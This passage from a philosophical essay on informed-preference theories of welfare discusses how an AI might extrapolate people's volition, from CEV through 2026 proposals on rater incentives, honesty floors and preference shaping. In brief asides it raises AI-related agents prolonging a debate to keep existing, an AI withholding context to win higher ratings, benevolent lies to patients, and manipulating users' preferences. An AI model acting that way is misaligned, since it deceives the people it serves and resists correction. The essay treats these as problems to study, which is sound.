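The cook's life wins. But each version's scores measure only how strong its preferences are relative to one another. Doubling all of the third version's scores would not change what it prefers or which gambles it would accept, but the totals would become 14, 16 and 24, and gardening would win. Tripling the first version's scores instead would give 32, 28 and 14, and the monk's life would win. To pick a winner, the designer needs a common scale, which is the problem Rosati took from Gibbard. The designer could give every version the same range from zero to ten, but that assumes a placid gardener's strongest preference matters exactly as much as a passionate monk's.

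Muehlhauser and Helm had hoped that neuroscience would make combining preferences easier. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few conditions that all seem reasonable. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this is a severe problem only if preferences are mere rankings, and that the brain also encodes the strength of preferences in the firing of neurons. That might supply the numbers in the table, but the parliament would also need to know how firing in the monk's brain compares with firing in the gardener's, and the AI may have given either of them extra neurons to help him think. The versions could also agree among themselves on how to compare the strengths of their preferences. Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, note that people who interact can settle on an arbitrary convention and may even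 come to see it as an objective truth. Such a convention could end the debate, but it would not be evidence of which life is best for the monk.

The outcome of trading also depends on what happens if the members can't agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, a randomly chosen member would then become dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that one member in a hundred wants to create a hell for the others, that the rest would create a heaven, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the other members, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would give up nearly everything to avoid it. A single version of the monk who bitterly hated the man he used to be could have the same bargaining power in the monk's own parliament.

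The members also might not vote in the monk's interest. One reader of the 2013 analysis suggested that they might prolong the debate to keep existing, or vote for whichever life would produce someone like themselves.

Treating the informed self's verdicts as evidence weakens the objection about conflicting verdicts, though the parliament contributes little to this. An AI that is only collecting evidence can accept that the evidence is inconclusive, and CEV already includes an instruction to leave the options open in that case. Arbital discusses a man with circular preferences about pizza toppings, and its suggestions include letting him choose his own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. An AI could likewise keep the monastery gate unlocked and let the monk visit the garden. This is harder to do for Hanna. If the AI builds the road, she can no longer live in a village that has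 never heard of cities, and if it doesn't, she can't leave.

### Heroin and the harvest supper

Muehlhauser and his co-author thought the parliament was immune to the objections about distorted recollection and madness, because none of its members has to live through several lives with amnesia. The parliament does avoid those objections, but Sobel discussed amnesia only because he thought a person could not learn enough from descriptions, or from living the lives in series. Without amnesia, that problem returns. In Hanna's parliament, one member has lived in the village and another has travelled, and neither can compare the two lives. Muehlhauser and his co-author admit that no member will have all the experience the comparison requires, and that members may misjudge their own lives as a result. They think this would defeat a definition of a person's good, but perhaps not Personal CEV if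 the members know enough between them.

How much harm the errors do depends partly on whether they cancel out. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict what a whole population would want more reliably than what any one person would, just as a pollster can predict an election without knowing how your neighbour will vote. Errors cancel out in this way if they are as likely to go in one direction as the other. But if becoming informed makes most people think less of lives like Hanna's, including more people will not correct the mistake.

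Yudkowsky responded by questioning whether living a life puts anyone in the best position to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he did not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin now. He wanted it to take account of the craving he would have as an addict, but to judge his possible futures by his present values, including how much he now cared about satisfying desires he did not yet have.

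The heroin case is convincing, and it counts against any theorist who treats a person's judgment of the life they are living as final. It also fits the refusal of Parfit's drug. But relying on present values has the opposite fault. The orphan monk's present values were formed in the monastery and may give him no reason to try the garden. Murphy's simple theory had the same weakness. Yudkowsky needs a way to tell the addict's new desire from the opera lover's, but both would say that they had not known what they were missing. He acknowledged that his proposal moved the objection into the problem of constructing the volition rather than answering it.

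Modelling these lives raised a further problem for Yudkowsky. If the AI simulates Hanna's village life in enough detail, the simulation may be a conscious person, and the AI would have created thousands of people and then ended their lives to advise one. He therefore wanted the AI to use abstract models that are not conscious. But a model in which nobody experiences anything is a description, and Sobel's argument began from the claim that some lives can't be assessed from a description. Yudkowsky accepted that banning conscious simulations might make predictions less accurate or systematically biased.

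In an epistemic use, the designer can partly reply that the AI only needs to predict what Hanna would say about the supper, not know what it is like for her. People make such predictions all the time, as when a friend who hates opera correctly tells you that you will love it. Prediction might therefore get around the claim that some lives must be lived to be judged. But even if the AI could predict the verdicts of the villager, the interpreter and someone who remembered being both, it would still need a way to decide which one to act on.

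Madness is less of a worry, because an AI that only predicts verdicts doesn't have to put anyone through the experiences that were supposed to cause a breakdown. Muehlhauser and his co-author warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random might consist mostly of insane versions of her. A designer could exclude those versions, but would need to be careful not to exclude converts and hermits, whose younger selves might also have called them mad.

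### Better off dead, on a consistent scale

The two authors left the fourth objection unanswered, but Yudkowsky thought he could answer it with some psychology. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and they typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Someone who had enjoyed a vastly better existence would therefore see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. But such judgments are inconsistent, and experimenters can manipulate them to make a person's preferences circular. An AI would have to turn them into consistent judgments about outcomes before it could use them. The AI could then give the resulting volition an accurate model of the actual person, showing which changes would delight her.

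Suppose death is worth 0, Hanna's village life 60 and Hanna+'s own existence 100. Hanna+ counts losses double, so the village life, 40 points below her own, feels like −80 to her. If she thinks of death as nothing and leaves it at 0, it looks better than the village. But if she measures death from her own position too, it comes to −200, and the village is better. Her wish for Hanna's death therefore comes from measuring the two outcomes from different starting points, and using the same starting point for both would remove it.

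Another reader of the analysis replied that a being so far above Hanna would want to raise her to its own level, and that this must be possible if the AI could extrapolate her that far. This may be true, but Hanna might refuse, and a designer would still need to know whether her current life is worth living.

Consistency alone does not guarantee that the village life is worth 60. An informed self could consistently value it at −10, and then prefer death for Hanna without making any error a psychologist could identify. Yudkowsky would rely on the accurate model of Hanna to prevent this. The model would show how much Hanna enjoys the harvest supper, but the volition would still have to determine how much that enjoyment counts. The fourth objection then becomes the objection about distorted recollection, which an epistemic use makes easier to tolerate but does not answer.

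## Choosing and computing an idealization, 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate people's preferences but did not specify exactly how. If some reasonable procedures end with the orphan monk gardening and others end with him back in the monastery, the designer needs a reason to choose one procedure over another. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether there could be such a reason.

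Carlsmith's essay is about value in general, including welfare. He considers a constitutive view, on which something is valuable relative to a person because she would favour it after an idealizing procedure. This view had been something like his best guess, and the essay explains what bothered him about it.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. Programmers could make Clippy cleverer without changing its goal by leaving the slot alone, but they wouldn't need to do this to find out what it values, because they could read the slot. People have no such slot; their wants, habits and principles are tangled together, and the procedure was supposed to turn them into something like Clippy's goal. A theorist therefore can't test a procedure by whether it preserves the person's values, since on her theory those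 values are whatever the procedure produces. If she tested it against an independent truth about value instead, she would face Enoch's dilemma.

Some procedures, such as brainwashing, still seem plainly wrong, but Carlsmith finds the line hard to draw. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Full information presumably includes this novel. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the book had opened her eyes.

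Full information might also produce someone very strange. Carlsmith thinks having it would take something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he imagines a version of himself with one. This version shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. It doesn't think the patterns are conscious, and it can't explain the appeal except to say that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith is inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead, but it warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien. Carlsmith asks what would make either description correct.

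### Looking for a standard

A theorist could try to justify a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it knows every fact about the world. But Carlsmith points out that one could also describe an enormous, fully informed mind that began as an ant, and it would be odd to give that mind much authority over what the ant should value. And if a woman can't work out how to weigh honesty against kindness from what she knows now, it is unclear why knowing everything would help.

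The theorist could instead let the person choose the procedure, as CEV partly does when it appeals to the people we wish we were. But she may be as divided about procedures as about anything else, and her choice may depend on something as trivial as what she had for breakfast. This approach also gives her views about procedures an authority that her other views lack. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Both are desires, so the theorist has to explain why the wish should take priority. And if Harriet preferred a procedure that shielded her beliefs from all further evidence, the theorist would have no grounds for saying that she had chosen badly.

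Letting a person's idealized self choose the procedure for idealizing her is circular unless someone first says how to idealize her. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the procedure doesn't help, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve too. A theorist might add more checks, such as having ten copies of her think for a thousand years while ten more copies approve every step. But Carlsmith sees no reason to stop at ten copies rather than a hundred, or at a thousand years rather than a billion.

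#### What Carlsmith leaves open

One can still hope that all reasonable procedures give the same answer, or one can tolerate some disagreement between them. None of Carlsmith's plausible informed selves would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. Tolerating disagreement is close to the incomparability reply, and it is equally unhelpful for Hanna's choice between the village and the travels.

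Some people would defer to reflection anyway, reasoning that they gain if the procedures converge and lose nothing if they don't. One reader of the essay objected that this holds only for people who are unsure what they value, since someone with firm convictions could give up a cause worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result.

Carlsmith prefers to treat informed selves as possible advisers and to let the actual person decide how far to trust each of them. He trusts a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost less as he imagines it building civilizations he couldn't understand. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to follow that self. He also argues that eventually somebody has to choose without a standard.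 If a person should do whatever she would do with full information, then a fully informed person who asks what to do learns only that she should do whatever she is going to do.

This gives up most of what informed preference theorists wanted from an account of welfare. People can still be wrong about means, as the woman with the bleach is, but beyond that they decide whom to trust. The orphan monk has to decide with a mind the monastery formed. Hanna may not get to decide at all, because the ministry has to approve or reject the road before she knows cities exist.

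### Paying for information about information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) define an informed preference mathematically in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. They can do so because they start with something like Clippy's slot. When AI is trained on human ratings, the rater often knows less than the AI, so she may reward answers that only look good. To avoid this, they want to reward an answer by the score she would give it if she knew everything the AI knows.

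They imagine a rater who has to choose an option and who has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each option in each possible state of the world. She doesn't know the true state, so she picks the option with the highest expected utility. A piece of information I can change her pick, and its value is:

> V(I) = U(option she picks with I) − U(option she picks without I) − price of I

The rater's most fully informed score for I is the expected value of V(I) given K, where K is everything the AI knows. In the informed preference schema, S+ is the rater with K added to her beliefs, and attitude A is an expected utility.

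This score can differ sharply from the one she would give on the spot. In one of their examples, the rater has to state the probability of an event, and her utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. She starts at 10 percent. A persuasive claim would raise her estimate to 40 percent, and further context would lower it to 20 percent. Using natural logarithms and ignoring prices, she values the claim at 0.31 when she has seen only that. Once she also knows the context, she judges that the claim alone would have been worth −0.05 and that the two together are worth 0.04. An AI rewarded according to her on-the-spot score will therefore show her the claim and leave out the context.

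#### The market

Buyers of information have a similar problem, since inspecting it before buying gives it to them for free. Martin Weiss and colleagues had proposed a market in which a language model inspects the information on the buyer's behalf and decides whether to buy. But inspecting a piece of information doesn't reveal its context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore treat each purchase as a new decision and let sellers offer more information about it. Buying that information is another such decision, and so on to a fixed depth. The buyer's agent makes the deepest decision first and keeps whatever it buys for the later ones.

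Their example about food shows why the agent has to keep the information it uses to decide what to buy. Someone can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. A third seller, asked which fact is worth buying, offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used this last fact only to choose between the other two and then forgot it, it would settle for rice, whereas if it keeps the fact, it can choose boiled legumes, the best option. The two researchers prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideally rational buyer would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that pays for the information it uses.

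#### When full information reverses the choice

The market suits sellers who already have their information. The method proposed for training an AI instead has copies of the same AI add information in turn until one of them expects to gain nothing by adding more. The rater then scores each contribution by how much it improved her choice, judging by everything she has now seen.

A small example shows how this can fail. The rater has to choose between options 0 and 1, and her expected utilities depend on what she knows:

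| What the rater knows | Option 0 | Option 1 | Her choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| I₁ and I₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I₁, I₂ and I₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything the AI knows | 0 | 1 | **1** |

I₁ and I₂ cost almost nothing, and I₃ costs 100. Full information favours option 1, and the lowest-cost way to get the rater to choose it is to show her I₁, which has a fully informed score of nearly 1. But if the first copy shows her I₁, a second copy can add I₂. The rater will then think the first copy made her choice worse by 1 and the second undid this, and she will score them accordingly. A third copy could bring her back to option 1 by showing her I₃, but this would cost 100 and raise its score by only 1. The first copy can foresee this, so it reveals nothing, and the rater stays with option 0.

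Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the rater's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right information. They haven't proved this, and even if it is true, the bound would be very loose here, where the rater loses 1 and the defence costs 100.

### A rater who never changes

This failure concerns incentives, since the table shows exactly what the informed rater would choose. Her choice is well defined because learning changes only her beliefs about the world and leaves her utility function the same. The order in which she learns things therefore makes no difference, which settles Railton's "big if" by assumption. Velleman's objection also no longer applies, because two accurate descriptions of the same fact have the same effect on her.

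The model gives the rater a reason to trust her informed self. The paper includes a proof that an ideally rational agent never expects free information to make her choices worse. The proof depends on the agent keeping the same utility function after she learns. Rosati's Vera has no such assurance, because she might come to care about different things if she felt what her friends feel.

Sobel would dispute the fixed utility function. Hanna's would have to assign a number to a life in which she loves the harvest supper and has never heard of a city. An AI could then describe the supper to her, and the model would supply the number. But if some lives must be lived to be judged, she can't work out the number from the description, and living both lives to find out might change how she values things. A defender could say that the number exists even though Hanna can't find it, but would then have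 to explain what makes it the right number. An informed preference theorist would presumably reply that the right number is the one that matches Hanna+'s preferences.

The method is much more convincing in the legumes example, because the diner already wants to avoid poison and lacks only some facts about how to do it.

### Accuracy and honesty as a floor

A designer could also hold an AI to standards that don't depend on what anybody would want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose training AI to be competent, meaning that its advice works, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. They call this a floor and would let the AI adapt to people's values only above it, because they don't trust those values enough to allow more. Their evidence includes a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

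Below the floor, this drops attitude A from the schema. A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens, whether or not anyone would approve of it. The improvements in I partly remain, but they now apply to the AI instead of S+. Kazeev and Phan remark that CEV's clauses about knowing more and thinking faster already include accuracy and competence.

They object that CEV's final test is still what people would want. For example, exaggerating a treatment's chances of success may help patients keep taking it. An AI that followed CEV might conclude that informed people would endorse such lies, and would then lie to patients. An AI with their floor would not tell these lies even if people would endorse them.

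They appeal to idealization again when they defend the floor, saying that it expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. This is an informed preference, but some people might reflect and still want comforting lies. They also argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules are preconditions for achieving almost any goal. That is a good argument for accuracy but a weak one for an absolute ban on benevolent lies, because they admit that such lies can improve outcomes. They also want researchers to build systems that learn what people would prefer given accurate information about the consequences, which again relies on the whole informed preference schema.

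The floor would stop the ministry's AI from lying to the villagers, but it would not determine whether the ministry should build the road. Kazeev and Phan treat growth versus conservation as a legitimate tradeoff, and they leave such tradeoffs to people's values.

### Flourishing on the user's terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare AI safety to psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century before it began to study well-being. Researchers take flourishing to include health, meaning, character and close relationships, which sounds like an objective list theory. But Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what an AI helps them achieve, and don't want it to impose any ideal of the good life.

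Their proposal therefore relies on S, instead of having the AI try to reach the verdict of an S+. S may authorize the AI to bring her immediate actions into line with her "higher-order goals". For example, a woman who keeps watching videos until three in the morning might ask it to interrupt her at midnight. They call this consented guidance and contrast it with technocratic imposition, where somebody else sets or enforces the goals.

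The higher-order goals serve as a modest informed self, since the woman's wish to sleep takes priority over her wish to watch another video. Consent also offers an answer to Carlsmith's question about Harriet. The wish to sleep takes priority because the woman asked for help with it. But people can ask only for things they have thought of. The orphan monk might authorize an AI to make him a better monk. If the AI told him about gardening for the sake of his flourishing, it would be guessing what he would want if he knew more.

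### Values in place of preferences

A ranking of options leaves out why someone ranks them that way. If a man puts his career before his family, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, consider this a basic fault in using preferences to guide AI. Economists have tried to correct preferences for bias or ignorance, but Edelman and colleagues reply that a theory of preferences can't specify what counts as full information. They would replace the bare preference in attitude A with "thick" models of value, which record what people care about, why, and how their values fit together.

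Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some people who first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids it went on to consider whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. An algorithm combines these judgments to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

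The word "wiser" brings back extrapolation, because a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to a better one. But the steps are short, and people can give reasons for them. Edelman and colleagues suggest that someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, which would help her decide when each matters more. Thinking of her bluntness as respect for her friends could help Vera, because it would give her a reason to ask whether they feel respected.

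However, participants judge what is wiser by the values they already have, so the method relies on their actual attitudes to settle how people should improve. Carlsmith's doubts about letting people choose their own procedure apply here too. The 89 percent figure is good evidence that people accept the method, but a group could agree that a process was fair and still pick the less wise value.

### Preferences that the AI helps to form

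Every version of the schema starts from S as she is, but Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether she stays that way for long. They review evidence that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to abstract values, and that these change and partly take shape through interaction with other people and technology. A weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. In a randomized study they cite, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. An AI that serves someone's preferences every day will also change them, and it could succeed by making them easier to satisfy.

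Kanwal and Tran therefore drop the fixed S and include her preferences in the system that the AI influences. At time t, the world is in state x, and the person has preferences θ and beliefs b. The AI takes action a through an interface with design m. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

> (xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The model behind the information market lets b change but holds θ fixed. Once θ can change, the designer has to decide which of a person's preferences count. A cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues permits only policies at least as good as doing nothing according to all the preferences in question. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real cases.

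They would have the AI aim at the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole interaction. This well-being replaces S+'s verdict and includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. Somebody still has to decide how to weight those two parts, and the AI has to estimate the person's well-being because it can't observe it.

They also limit how the AI may change people. One constraint caps the conflict between a person's layers of preference. If a man gambles but wishes he saved more, an AI could reduce the conflict by helping him stop gambling, which is the sort of change they have in mind, but it could also reduce it by persuading him that saving is pointless.

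Another constraint is that the person should not reject what happened when she looks back on it with her final preferences. But the AI has helped to form those preferences, and someone who took Parfit's addictive drug might also look back with complete approval. Kanwal and Tran recognize the danger of manipulation, and also want the changes to be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. These requirements would count against an AI that lied to its users. They are harder to apply to an AI that recommends Carlsmith's novel, because the book contains no falsehoods and the altruist would stop calling it manipulation once she had read it.
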